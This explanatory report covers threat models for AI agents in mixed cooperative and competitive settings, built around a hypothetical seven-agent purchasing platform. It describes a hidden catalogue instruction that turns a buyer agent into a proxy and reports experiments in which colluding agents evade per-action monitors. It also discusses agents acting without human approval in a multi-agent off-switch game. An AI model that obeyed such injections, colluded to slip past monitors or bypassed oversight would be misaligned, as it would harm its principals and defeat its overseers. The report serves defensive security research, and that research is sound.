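# Threat models for AI agents with shifting, partial alliances

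## What a threat model is and what partial alliances add to it

A threat model is a statement of what somebody wants to protect, who might harm it, and what those parties can do and want. Security engineers write one when they design or review a system, so that they can address the likely dangers first. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2024), a research group within the American foundation MITRE Engenuity, bases its method on four questions: what the team is working on, what could go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether it did a good job.

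Those questions leave the number of parties open, but official definitions tend to include only two. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines *threat modeling* as a risk assessment that covers "the attack and defense sides" of a system or a piece of data. That description fits a bank's server and the thieves trying to break into it better than it fits AI agents working for different companies, which may need each other for one purpose while competing over another. This is a partial alliance, in which agents cooperate on some matters but remain rivals or strangers on others.

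### Agents and the parties they act for

An AI agent is a system that takes actions over many steps towards a goal that somebody has set for it. Today it is usually a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, with access to tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a payment account. Unlike a chatbot, which answers and waits, an agent checks the results of its actions and changes course when they go wrong (Gradient Institute, *New report examines risks and controls for AI agents*). *When AI agents interact* (Solomon, 2026) lists booking appointments, checking stock and drafting emails among the jobs that Australian organisations already give to agents.

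An agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses the word in this sense, which is close to its meaning in law and economics. The security literature also uses it in other senses. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, calls every separately addressable participant a principal, so the agents themselves are principals. In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026), the principal can be a supervisor agent that assigns subtasks to other agents. This report uses the first sense, which is more useful for threat models because it separates the software that acts from the party that gains.

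Rauba and colleagues have good reason to use economists' terms, because an agent has information that its principal lacks, and the two may have different goals. A company that sends an agent to buy steel sees the invoice but seldom the messages that led up to it.

A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents that affect one another by sending messages or by changing something they share. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) covers both closed systems, in which a team of agents works on one task, and open systems, in which agents with possibly competing objectives share an environment. Industry guidance focuses more on teams. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used guidance on software security, describes agents that coordinate "to achieve shared or distributed goals" in its *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025). That description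 fits agents that one company built for one job, but it is hard to apply to a marketplace.

### A purchasing platform with seven agents

In one hypothetical example, seven agents work on a website where companies order supplies. S1, S2 and S3 sell for three rival firms. B1 and B2 buy for two unconnected companies. The settlement agent, P, acts for the company that runs the website and releases a buyer's money to a seller once the buyer's agent confirms delivery. The auditor, A, acts for an outside audit firm. It reads the orders, messages and payments and reports anything irregular.

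The platform is invented but plausible. Gradient Institute's *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a study the Australian government commissioned, describes potential uses such as a procurement agent negotiating with a supplier's agent, and agents competing in online marketplaces or auctions.

An agent's interest in a matter is what its principal stands to gain or lose from it, as long as the agent is doing its job. To keep the example simple, suppose the platform's operator earns a flat fee per order and the audit firm earns the same amount whatever A finds. The interests are then as follows.

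| Matter | Sellers (S1, S2, S3) | Buyers (B1, B2) | Settlement (P) | Auditor (A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General level of prices | Gain when it rises | Gain when it falls | Little at stake | No stake in the level; its job is to report price-fixing |
| Who gets a particular order, or the last of the stock | Each against the other two | Against each other when stock is short | Little at stake | Little at stake |
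| Honest payment | Each gains when the others are honest, and could gain from a false invoice of its own | Each gains when the others are honest, and could gain by denying a delivery that came | In favour | In favour |
| Survival of the platform | In favour | In favour | In favour | In favour |

The three sellers have the most to gain from high prices, and they share that interest against the buyers. But each seller also wants to take orders from the other two, and the easiest way to do that is to undercut them, so their rivalry keeps prices down.

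Honest payment seems to set six principals against one, but which principal is the one changes. If S1 bills for goods it never shipped, the buyer loses money, the operator has a dispute to handle, and S2 and S3 face a rival with extra money for discounts. A week later, B2 may deny receiving a delivery that did arrive, and S1 may then be the injured party. All seven principals want the platform to survive, though each would prefer that someone else bear the cost.

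None of the 63 ways to split the seven agents into two camps puts all allies together and all opponents apart. Any split that puts S1 and B1 in the same camp ignores their conflict over price, and any split that separates them ignores their shared interest in the platform's survival and, when a third agent is cheating, in honest payment. The same problem arises for all six pairs of a seller and a buyer. It also arises for the three pairs of sellers, who gain together from high prices but compete for each order, and for the two buyers, who both gain from low prices but may both need the last pallet in the warehouse. That makes ten of the 21 possible pairs, any one of which is enough to rule out every split.

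The platform is ordinary in this respect. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes most realistic settings as mixtures of cooperation and competition. Hammond and colleagues likewise say that the goals in the vast majority of real strategic interactions are neither identical nor completely opposed. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, calls such settings general-sum games, meaning that the players' gains and losses need not cancel out.

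### Coalitions, proxies and changes of side

A coalition is a set of agents that coordinate their actions, whether or not they agreed to do so. Political scientists sometimes define the term more narrowly. In *Coalitions*, a review of the game theory on the subject, Humphreys (2008) reserves the word for two or more agents that have entered an agreement enforced by an outside authority. He reasons that people whose actions merely coincide may each be following their own interest, in which case calling them a group adds nothing to the explanation.

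The narrower definition leaves out self-enforcing coordination, as Humphreys acknowledges, which is a serious omission for a security team. No court will enforce a price-fixing deal between S1, S2 and S3, but they can still keep prices high without exchanging a message if each matches the others' increases and none undercuts. Coordination can also appear where no principal seems to have wanted it. Researchers concluded this about one laboratory's agents in an episode that Mint's *OpenAI bots took control of German website, found ways to bypass restrictions* covered in 2026.

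The broad definition also has a drawback. Three sellers that raise prices because steel has become more expensive look, from the outside, much like three sellers that keep prices high together. Whoever applies the definition has to tell the two cases apart, and a price chart will rarely be enough.

A proxy is an agent that serves the ends of a party other than its principal, knowingly or not. Suppose the firm behind S2 hides an instruction in its product catalogue. B1 reads it and from then on orders from S2 whatever the price. B1 is now a proxy for S2's firm, though B1's own company still pays for the orders. The Gradient Institute describes a larger version, a Sybil attack, in which one agent poses as many separate traders, either by making up identities or by compromising other agents to act for it.

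Side-switching is a change in whose goals an agent's actions serve. B1 switched when it read the catalogue, and it will switch back if its company notices and repairs it. Some switches involve no attack. If the firm behind S3 lawfully buys the company behind B2, then B2 has a new principal, and S1 and S2 are competing to sell to a competitor's subsidiary.

An agent may also switch sides on one matter and stay loyal on the rest. B1 can favour S2 with every order and still bargain hard over delivery dates. Anyone who watched only the delivery talks would see B1 acting loyally and conclude that it was loyal overall.

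### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of multi-agent systems by how the agents' goals relate and by whether people want the agents to cooperate. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate between agents that have the same goal. For example, two self-driving cars both need to let an ambulance through, but one pulls left, the other pulls right, and together they block the road. Conflict is a failure to cooperate between agents whose goals differ but overlap, as when fishing fleets empty a lake that could have fed all of them for years. Collusion is cooperation where people want competition, for instance between petrol stations whose pricing software settles on higher prices.

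Some of these terms are stricter than in everyday speech, and others are looser. Agents have "the same goal" only if they rank every outcome identically. Members of a team that wins or loses as a whole meet this definition, but two agents that each want a prize only one can win do not. Conflict covers any outcome, between agents with partly overlapping goals, for which some alternative would have been better for at least one of them and worse for none, even if there is no hostility. Collusion in the ordinary sense is secretive and deliberate, but Hammond and colleagues point out that intent is hard to ascribe to simple trading software, and that agents may arrive at collusion because it benefits them, without any developer having planned it.

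The scheme leaves out the combination of completely opposed goals and a missed joint benefit. When goals are completely opposed, one side's gain is always the other's loss, so no joint benefit is possible.

The classification depends on the matter being decided, and two agents usually deal with each other on several matters, so the same pair can show all three failures at once. Suppose S1 and B1 agree on an order for delivery on "05/06", which S1 records as 5 June and B1 as 6 May. B1's company waits a month for parts that both sides wanted it to have on time, which is miscoordination. On a second order, B1's company would pay up to 100 and S1's firm would accept 80, but each agent holds out for better terms until the offer lapses. This is conflict, because any price between the two figures would have left both firms better off. Meanwhile, B1 has been giving S1 inflated ratings in return for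 a discount on small items. This is collusion, because B2 relies on those ratings and S2 and S3 lose orders as a result.

Fixing one of these failures can worsen another. A private channel for free conversation would help S1 and B1 clear up the date and perhaps agree on a price, but it would also make the ratings deal easier to hide. The Gradient Institute recommends fixed message formats, which leave less room for misreading and secret bargains, but presumably also less room for honest bargaining.

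The scheme also starts from agents' goals, which shifting, partial alliances make uncertain. Hammond and colleagues cover weaknesses that attackers exploit under a separate heading, multi-agent security. If B1 orders from S2 at inflated prices, that could be a poor bargain, collusion or theft, depending on whose goals B1 is serving, and a hidden instruction changes whose goals those are.

### What has to change in the threat model

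Yang and colleagues require a threat model for a multi-agent system to state the adversary's position and capabilities, how long its influence lasts, and which party and property need protection. An adversary may be outside the system, enter as an ordinary user, control one or more member agents, or control shared machinery such as the router or the monitoring. Many of the settings researchers evaluate keep these facts fixed for a whole run. Real systems admit new agents, reroute messages, and grant and withdraw authority as they run, and Yang and colleagues say the threat model should track those changes.

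When alliances are partial, a threat model also needs to record who sides with whom on each matter. This affects whose evidence the auditor can trust. S1 is a useful witness if A suspects S2 of false invoices, because the fraud hurts S1's firm, but S1 is one of the suspects if A thinks the sellers are propping up prices. A list that marks each agent once as trusted or untrusted can't record this difference. A also can't settle the pricing case by examining the sellers one at a time, since each may be following a sensible pricing rule and the harm comes from the three rules together.

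Anyone responsible for such a platform therefore faces three questions. How can a threat model represent interests that overlap on some matters and conflict on others, and stay accurate as agents join, leave and change owners? What does a model with one defender and one attacker leave out? And since people have often fought beside allies they did not trust, how much can we learn from human conflict about what software agents will do?

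## What a two-sided adversary model assumes and what it hides

A two-sided adversary model sets a defender against a single attacker who controls everything hostile. Game theorists studied one classic form, contests between two players in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Cryptographers and designers of distributed systems studied the other, groups in which one adversary controls some of the members. Much of the appeal of both forms is that they offer mathematical guarantees, but these guarantees depend on assumptions that can fail in a marketplace of rival agents.

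### Two players with opposite interests

In a zero-sum game, the players' gains and losses add up to zero. Suppose a cheat sends the purchasing platform one false invoice a day, and the settlement agent, P, has time to check either the large invoices or the small ones. An unchecked false invoice costs the platform 30 if it is large and 10 if it is small, and a checked one costs nothing. The cheat can take 10 a day by sending small invoices if P always checks the large ones, or 30 a day by sending large invoices if P always checks the small ones.

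P does better by choosing at random. If it checks the large invoices with probability *p*, a large false invoice costs 30(1 − *p*) on average and a small one costs 10*p*. Both cost 7.5 when *p* = 3/4. The cheat can likewise take 7.5 on average, whatever P checks, by sending a large invoice one day in four.

In every finite two-player zero-sum game, the lowest average loss that a defender can guarantee equals the highest average gain that an attacker can guarantee. John von Neumann proved this result, the minimax theorem, in 1928. P doesn't need to know who the cheat is or how well it reasons, because the ceiling of 7.5 holds whatever the cheat does.

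That ceiling would hold even if the other player weren't hostile, but aiming for it might then be a poor choice. For example, B1 and S1 lost an order by holding out for better terms. If B1's firm had paid 90 in advance, halfway between the two sides' limits, each firm would have gained 10. But if B1 treats S1 as an opponent that only wants to hurt it, the worst result of ordering is a loss of 90 and the worst result of not ordering is zero, so B1 never orders. Its company avoids any loss but misses a gain of 10 on every deal.

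### A third player

With three players the theorem fails, even when gains and losses still cancel. Suppose a fraud needs S1 to send a false invoice and B2 to confirm a delivery that never happened, both in the same half of the day. The auditor, A, can watch either the morning or the afternoon, but not both. The fraud works if S1 and B2 both act in the half that A isn't watching.

If A tosses a coin to choose which half to watch, the fraud succeeds at most half the time, and A can't guarantee a lower rate. The success rate that S1 and B2 can guarantee depends on how they coordinate. If they share a secret coin toss, they always pick the same half, A can't predict which, and they succeed half the time. If each tosses its own coin, they both pick the unwatched half only one time in four. As long as they choose separately, no other odds give them a better rate against an auditor that has learned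 those odds.

The expected amount of fraud is therefore a half or a quarter, depending on what passes between S1 and B2, and the rules of the game alone don't determine which. A can make the theorem apply again by treating S1 and B2 as one opponent. This is a sound precaution, but it requires A to decide in advance who is allied with whom.

Game theorists often turn instead to the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium gives the same payoffs, and a player can safely use its strategy from any of them. With three players, different equilibria can give different payoffs, and strategies taken from different equilibria may not form an equilibrium when combined. Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, add that the definition rules out gains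 only for a player acting alone, so three players who change strategies together might all do better.

### One adversary behind every corrupted party

Cryptographers use the second form of the model in secure multiparty computation, which lets several parties compute a joint result, such as the lowest of several sealed bids, without showing one another their inputs. *MPC with Friends and Foes* (Alon, Omri and Paskin-Cherniavsky, 2020) explains that the classical definitions assume a single adversary controls all the corrupted parties. A malicious adversary can make those parties break the protocol in any way, while a semi-honest one follows the protocol but tries to learn more than it should. A protocol counts as secure if the adversary can do no more harm than it could in an ideal world where a trusted party collected the inputs and handed out the results.

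Designers of distributed systems have a similar idea, the Byzantine fault, in which a component may behave in any way, including maliciously. The standard problem is to get all the sound components to agree on a value despite the faulty ones. Beerliová-Trubíniová, Hirt and Riser state in *Efficient Byzantine Agreement with Faulty Minority* that this is possible without a trusted setup only if fewer than a third of the participants are faulty. In the usual notation, *n* participants can tolerate *f* faulty ones if *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1.

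The platform has seven agents, so it tolerates two faulty ones. Suppose the agents keep a joint record of which deliveries arrived. Two faulty agents may stay silent, so an entry can't require more than five votes. Any two groups of five share at least three members (5 + 5 − 7). At most two of those three are faulty, so at least one is sound, and a sound agent doesn't vote both ways. Two contradictory entries therefore can't both get five votes.

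If three of seven agents are faulty, the other agents can require only four votes. Two groups of four may share just one member, and if that member is faulty, it can report "delivered" to one group and "not delivered" to the other. In general, with *n* agents of which *f* are faulty, the two groups share at least *n* − 2*f* members, and this number must be larger than *f*.

A trusted setup relaxes the limit. If someone all the agents trust hands out signing keys beforehand, and messages arrive within a known time, the agents can reach agreement even when any minority of them is faulty, which on the platform means up to three of the seven. With or without this setup, the record they agree on may still be false. All seven can agree that B1 reported a missing delivery without any of them knowing whether the truck came.

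### The case for a single attacker, and its conditions

The main argument for the model is that one attacker in control of all the agents could order any moves that several attackers would make separately. A guarantee against the single attacker therefore also covers attackers who are in conflict with each other, and the defender doesn't need to find out which of them are communicating. *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) gives a related reason for wanting proofs of this kind, which is that participants can invent arbitrarily subtle tactics, so testing a protocol against the attacks its designer thought of isn't enough.

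The argument works only if the single attacker is large enough to account for all the faulty agents. Suppose one criminal group has hijacked S1 and S2, and an unconnected group has hijacked B1 and B2. Each group is within the limit of two, but the platform has four faulty agents. A designer who asks how many agents "the attacker" could capture may well answer two, which is correct for each group but undercounts the total.

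To stand in for several attackers, the single attacker must also be willing to do anything. Analysts often reasonably assume a thief who wants money, but then the number of thieves matters. A lone thief who skims a little from each order has a reason to keep the platform running, while two rivals who each expect the other to empty the accounts have a reason to take everything quickly. A model with one profit-seeking attacker can therefore understate the damage from two.

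Rivalry also gives the defender options that the two-sided model leaves out. If S1 and S2 are both sending false invoices, each would benefit if the other were caught. The platform could offer a lighter penalty to whichever firm brings evidence first. This offer would do little against a single attacker who owns both agents, so a designer using only the two-sided model has no reason to try it. The offer needs safeguards, because S1 could also invent evidence to get rid of an honest competitor.

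### Honest agents with interests of their own

Aiyer and colleagues object to dividing participants into correct and faulty. They study services that several organisations run together without a central authority. A participant in such a service may depart from the protocol because it is broken or malicious, or because departing saves it money. The Byzantine model counts both as faults and needs a limit on how many participants are faulty, but no such limit is credible if every participant could gain by cheating a little.

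Their alternative, the BAR model, has three kinds of participant. Byzantine participants may do anything, altruistic ones follow the protocol even when doing so is against their interest, and rational ones follow it unless they gain by departing from it. A protocol is BAR-tolerant if its guarantees hold for all non-Byzantine participants even if the rational ones depart from it for their own gain. In a stricter class of protocols, following the rules exactly is also each rational participant's best choice.

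To show that this can work, Aiyer and colleagues built a backup service whose members store one another's files. If a member signs a promise to keep a file and later returns the wrong data, it has given signed proof that it broke the promise. A member that doesn't reply is harder to punish, because no outsider can tell whether it failed to send a message or the complaint against it is false. The protocol therefore lets members refuse service to a silent partner, gives late members extra work, and makes honest and dishonest messages take the same resources to send where a member can choose between them. The prototype backed up 100 megabytes to ten machines in under four minutes, and the owner could recover the data after three of the machines failed.

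The protocols assume that every non-Byzantine member may be selfish, so they tolerate slightly fewer Byzantine members, at most (*n* − 2)/3. On the platform, that means one agent instead of two. They also need a trusted authority to control who joins. The hardest condition for a marketplace to meet is that rational participants don't collude. Aiyer and colleagues classify colluders as Byzantine, so three sellers who keep prices high together count as three Byzantine agents, which exceeds the limit and voids the guarantee.

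To account for collusion, Abraham and colleagues call a set of strategies *k*-resilient if no coalition of up to *k* players can depart from it in a way that makes even one member better off. They rule out a gain to even one member because that member may control the others, for instance by hijacking them, or may pay them to go along. An ordinary Nash equilibrium is 1-resilient. A set of strategies is *t*-immune if up to *t* players can do anything without making the rest worse off. A (*k*, *t*)-robust set combines the two properties: coalitions of up to *k* players still gain nothing by departing, whatever up to *t* other players do.

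The main example is a secret divided into shares, all of which are needed to read it. A selfish player wants to collect the other shares and withhold its own. In the solution, a trusted mediator deals new shares each round. They are shares of the real secret with probability α and of a dummy otherwise, and the players can't tell which until they have exchanged them. If anyone withholds a share, everyone stops. Suppose learning the secret along with everyone else is worth 2 to a player, learning it alone is worth 6 and not learning it is worth 0. Withholding then yields 6α on average and cooperating yields 2, so nobody gains by withholding if α is at most 1/3. At α = 1/3, the players need three rounds on average.

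When all shares are needed, the scheme withstands coalitions of all but one player, which would be six of the platform's seven agents. This is far above the Byzantine limit of two because the designer knows that each colluder would rather learn the secret than not. Cryptography can replace the mediator, but it introduces a small chance of error.

That knowledge can be wrong. For example, a cartel might prefer that nobody learn the lowest honest price. Abraham and colleagues allow for *t* unpredictable players because real users often have unexpected preferences. They cite studies of the file-sharing network Gnutella, where a selfish user would seem to have no reason to share. Almost 70 percent of users shared nothing, but the top 1 percent of sharing hosts supplied nearly half of the responses.

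### Listing who might act together

A limit of two treats every pair of agents alike, but on the platform, the three sellers are more likely to act together than S1, P and A are. The cryptographers Martin Hirt and Ueli Maurer replaced the limit with an adversary structure, which lists the sets of participants that the adversary might control. Agreement is possible if and only if no three sets on the list together include all the participants. The older rule is a special case of this one. With seven agents, the limit is two because three pairs include at most six agents, while three sets of three can include all seven.

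Suppose the operator's list has five entries: the three sellers together, the two buyers together, S2 with B1, P alone, and A alone. No three of these cover all seven agents, so the sound agents can always reach agreement, even if the entire cartel is faulty. The operator then learns that P and A run on the same company's servers and adds the pair to the list. The sellers, the buyers, and the new pair together cover all seven agents, so agreement is no longer guaranteed. An operator who only counted faulty agents would miss how much the link between P and A matters.

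Fitzi, Hirt and Maurer, in *General Adversaries in Unconditional Multi-party Computation*, refine the idea by listing pairs of sets. Each pair has one set of participants the adversary fully controls and one set it can only read. This suits a marketplace in which a firm has hijacked one agent and only reads another's messages.

Hirt and Tschudi, in *Efficient General-Adversary Multi-Party Computation*, consider lists closer to real requirements than a simple limit when the group is small, but warn that a list can grow exponentially with the number of participants. Seven agents can form 127 non-empty sets, and thirty can form more than a billion. The adversary is still a single attacker that picks one set from the list, and in the basic version it doesn't switch sets over time.

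### Leaks to honest agents

The classical definition of secure computation limits what the adversary learns. Alon and colleagues observe that it does not limit what honest parties learn about each other. A protocol can therefore count as secure even if it reveals one honest party's secrets to another, which is a serious gap when those parties are rivals.

Suppose the seven agents jointly compute the lowest of the sellers' sealed bids, using a standard protocol that withstands two malicious parties. Each bid is split into seven shares, one per agent, and any three shares reveal it. If P and B1 are malicious, they hold only two shares of each bid, so they can't read any of them. But they can send their shares to S2, which adds its own and reads what S1 and S3 bid without breaking any rule. Telling S2 to delete unexpected messages may not help, since agents can't always erase data reliably and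 the attackers can hide the shares inside messages the protocol requires.

Alon and colleagues define a stronger standard, security with friends and foes, in which up to *t* malicious parties cannot leak private inputs to any group of up to *h* honest ones. They prove that *m* parties can compute every function to this standard, under usual cryptographic assumptions, if and only if 2*t* + *h* < *m*. With seven agents, the guarantee can cover leaks to groups of up to four honest agents if one agent is malicious, up to two if two are malicious, and none if three are malicious.

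Counting the curious parties as extra attackers and using a protocol that withstands *t* + *h* attackers doesn't work in general. Some functions can be computed safely under the new standard but not against *t* + *h* malicious parties. Some protocols also withstand *t* + 1 malicious parties but still let *t* of them leak information to an honest one, because the guarantee doesn't restrict what honest parties learn.

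*Threshold-Optimal MPC With Friends and Foes* (Melissaris, Ravi and Yakoubov, 2022) compares a weak and a strong version of the standard. The weak version considers the honest parties' view alone, while the strong version considers it combined with the attackers' view. If S2 might later join the attackers and pool its notes with theirs, the strong version is the relevant one.

### Agents that are safe alone and unsafe together

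Every attack described so far has needed at least one corrupted agent. Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, studied teams in which all the agents work as designed but the user who assigns the task is malicious. They compared a single agent with several kinds of team on 100 harmful web-browsing tasks, all running OpenAI's GPT-4o. The single agent refused 75 tasks at the planning stage and completed 10. A coordinator with four specialists, each limited to one type of browser action, refused 45 at that stage and completed 31. A specialist told only to fill in a form is unlikely to recognise the purpose behind the instruction.

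Splitting the work among specialists seems to matter more than having several agents. A coordinator with a single helper completed 5 of the harmful tasks, fewer than the agent working alone, while a coordinator with two specialists completed 38. GPT-4o is an old model, and results varied with the model and the type of task, so the exact figures won't apply to other models and tasks. But a search for faulty agents would have found none in any of these teams.

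*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about human oversight in a setting where nobody is malicious. An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017), a single agent can act at once, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off. If it is unsure whether the action would help, it has a reason to wait, as long as it expects the person to stop a harmful action and allow a useful one.

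People make mistakes, so the agent's confidence matters. Agrawal and colleagues represent the agent's estimate of the action's value with an average μ and a standard deviation σ, and the person's tendency to err with β. The agent waits when μ is between −σ²/2β and σ²/2β. Outside that range, it is confident enough to decide for itself.

In the next example, two agents are each in charge of one advertising campaign, under the same marketing manager. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48. With σ and β both equal to 1, the limit is 0.5, so either agent on its own would wait. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the result is 40 percent of the first campaign's value plus 60 percent of the second's. The agents' expected payoffs are as follows, with agent 1's first.

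| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 acts** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

If agent 2 waits, agent 1 does slightly better by acting (0.41 against 0.39). Once agent 1 acts, agent 2 also does better by acting (0.10 against 0.03). Both launch without approval, although by its own estimate each would have done better if both had waited. Each acts to avoid the risk that the manager, given the choice, will run only the other's campaign.

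These margins are thin, and the example looks chosen to sit near the limit, so the general result is more informative. If the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values, agents that are corrigible alone remain corrigible together, however many there are. A small departure from that sum can break this result. For instance, if acting together adds a bonus of 0.15, an agent that values its own action at 0.40 now values its contribution at 0.55, which is over the limit. Agrawal and colleagues report the same failure under a range of other ways of combining values.

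The formal analysis covers two agents that share one true payoff and one overseer, choose at the same moment and can't communicate. Separate principals would probably make matters worse, as Agrawal and colleagues expect. An example in an earlier version of *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* supports this. Two nations' cyber-defence agents each get 6 if both wait for human approval and 3 if both act. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Each agent does best by matching the other's choice, so if each fears the other will act, both can end up acting and getting 3. In a two-sided model, one of the nations would have to be the attacker. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) analyses a defending agent facing an adversary, but neither the two nations nor the two advertising agents fit those roles.

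### Colluders and bystanders in an experiment

Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) built *ORBIT*, a test framework, to answer questions such as how well defences that work against one bad agent cope with two. It lets researchers change the attack, the defence or the way the agents are connected while keeping everything else fixed. The tasks cover web browsing, desktop use, coding, customer service and the sharing of limited resources.

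A language model judge scores each agent 0 if it refused to take part in the attack, 0.5 if it planned harmful steps and 1 if it carried them out. An attack succeeds if at least one agent scores 1. The average score across agents measures how far the attack spread, and runs without an attack measure how much a defence impairs ordinary work.

In the coding test, several agents fixed different faults in the same codebase while one compromised agent, or a colluding pair, worked against the project. Hagag and colleagues compared four defences. The first was a set of security instructions in the agents' prompts. The second was a monitor that judged each action separately, and the third was a guardian that judged each action with a memory of earlier ones. The fourth, dual-LLM, used a second, isolated model to summarise tool output before it reached the agent. The table gives the share of attacks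 that succeeded, with 95 percent intervals in brackets.

| Defence | One compromised agent | Two colluding agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% (58–83) | 30% (19–44) |
| Security instructions | 64% (50–76) | 40% (28–54) |
| Monitor | 12% (6–24) | 30% (19–44) |
| Guardian | 12% (6–24) | 34% (22–48) |
| Dual-LLM | 48% (35–62) | 24% (14–37) |

The monitor and the guardian each cut the lone agent's success by 60 percentage points but had no measurable effect on the pair. Hagag and colleagues explain that each colluder's actions can look harmless when judged separately. The guardian's memory didn't solve this problem, so keeping a history isn't enough on its own.

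The intervals are too wide to rule out a modest benefit, and the colluders did worse than the lone agent when there was no defence. In another test, where agents assigned software jobs to developers, colluders gained no advantage even without a defence. The attacks used fixed scripts, and attackers who adapted to the defences would probably do better.

The coding result counts against the common practice of checking agents one at a time. A company that tested its monitor only on single compromised agents would have seen an excellent result and had no warning about pairs. The result doesn't count against the cryptographers' stronger model, which would treat the pair as one adversary with two agents and cover what they could do jointly.

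In the same experiments, the monitor wrongly blocked at least one action in 28 percent of the harmless tasks. Raising its threshold removed the false alarms but increased the lone attacker's success rate from 12 to 30 percent. The dual-LLM defence never labels anyone an enemy, but it lowered the share of coding faults the agents fixed by about 9 percentage points, whether or not an attack was under way.

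The monitor's false alarms did little harm in the test, because the blocked agents tried again and finished about as much work as before. They were all on one team and had time to retry. On the purchasing platform, a false alarm that delays S3 for an hour may hand the order to S1. If S1 learns what triggers the monitor, it has a reason to make S3 set off the alarm.

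## Representing goals that partly overlap

A limit on the number of faulty agents, or a list of sets of agents that might act together, specifies who could cause harm but not what each agent wants. On the purchasing platform, S1 and B1 both want an order to go through, but they disagree about the price. Game theorists, AI researchers, social psychologists and economists who study war have each developed a way to represent such relationships, though each way leaves something out.

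### The shared and opposed parts of a payoff

In *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, Kalai and Kalai (2011) split any two-player game into a team game, in which both players receive the same payoff, and a zero-sum game. If the players' payoffs are *a* and *b*, each gets (*a* + *b*)/2 in the team game. In the zero-sum game, the first player gets (*a* − *b*)/2 and the second loses that amount. For example, payoffs of 6 and 2 become 4 each, plus a transfer of 2 from the second player to the first.

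For the order that S1 and B1 lost earlier, B1's company would pay up to 100 and S1's firm would accept as little as 80, so a deal creates a shared gain of 20. At a price of 96, S1's firm gains 16 and B1's company gains 4, which is equivalent to each gaining 10 and the buyer then transferring 6 to the seller. At a price of 84, the seller transfers 6 to the buyer instead. Haggling over the price changes only the transfer, but the whole shared gain is lost if either side walks away.

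The split also gives a way to decide what two partial allies should agree to. In Kalai and Kalai's example, two hot-dog vendors choose each day between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. The first vendor earns $3 per customer and the second earns $1, and they divide the customers equally if they choose the same place. Each vendor earns more at the beach whatever the other does, so both go there, and they earn $300 and $100. If the second vendor moved to the airport, their joint earnings would rise from $400 to $680.

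In the team game, each vendor's best result is half of that total, or $340. In the zero-sum game, the first vendor can guarantee a gain of $100, and the second can prevent any larger gain. Adding the two parts gives $440 and $240. The vendors can reach those figures if the first takes the beach and pays the second $160 to work at the airport. Kalai and Kalai point out that the main theories of bargaining and arbitration all give this division when players can make side payments.

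The answer depends on binding agreements, payments between the players, and players who care only about the average amount of money they receive. It also leaves out effects on anyone outside the pair. When B1 gives S1 inflated ratings in return for a discount, the shared part is positive and the losses of B2, S2 and S3 are not counted, so the calculation does not distinguish this corrupt bargain from an honest one.

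*Cooperative strategic games* (2021) defines a value that matches Kalai and Kalai's when there are two players. Hao and colleagues give a simpler formula for any number of agents, in which an agent's payoff is α times a private part plus (1 − α) times a part that the whole group shares. An agent with α = 1 cares only about itself, and one with α = 0 cares only about the group. But a single α can't show which agents share a particular interest. For example, S1 shares its interest in high prices with two other agents and its interest in the platform's survival with all six.

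An agent's degree of self-interest matters, as Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues (2026) found in *Even More Deception* using the party game Werewolf. In the game, six villagers try to identify and vote out two hidden werewolves, who kill a player each night. When language models played all eight parts with their normal goals, the village won about 71 percent of games. The researchers then told one player to care only about its own survival. When that player was on the village's side, the village's win rate fell by 13.75 percentage points on average.

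The drop was largest when the selfish player was the Doctor. With Alibaba's model Qwen 3.5, a selfish Doctor protected itself 38 percent of the time, up from 5.7 percent. Each setting had only 30 games per model, and few of the individual drops were statistically significant, so the average is more informative than any single result. The selfish player was neither a traitor, since it was not trying to help the werewolves win, nor a full ally. Fauchard and colleagues found that its public statements gave little sign of the change.

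### Alignment one matter at a time

*Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent's alignment by whom it is aligned with and on what, rather than by a single degree of loyalty. It adapts a model of public controversy to populations that can include both people and AI agents. In the simplest version of the model, misalignment on a matter is the probability that two randomly chosen members of the population have incompatible goals.

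The platform's seven agents form 21 pairs. The six pairs of a seller and a buyer want opposite things on the general level of prices, so the score there is 6/21, or 0.29. The three pairs of sellers clash over who gets a particular order, and so do the two buyers when stock is short, which gives 4/21, or 0.19. No pair conflicts over the platform's survival, so that score is zero. S1 and S2 are aligned on prices and opposed on orders, a combination Kierans and colleagues call "strange bedfellows".

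The full version accounts for partial conflict and for how much each party cares. Each pair of goals has a conflict value and each party gives the matter a weight, all between 0 and 1. The pair's score is the conflict value times the square root of the product of the two weights, so it is zero if either party doesn't care. The population's misalignment on that matter is the average score over all pairs.

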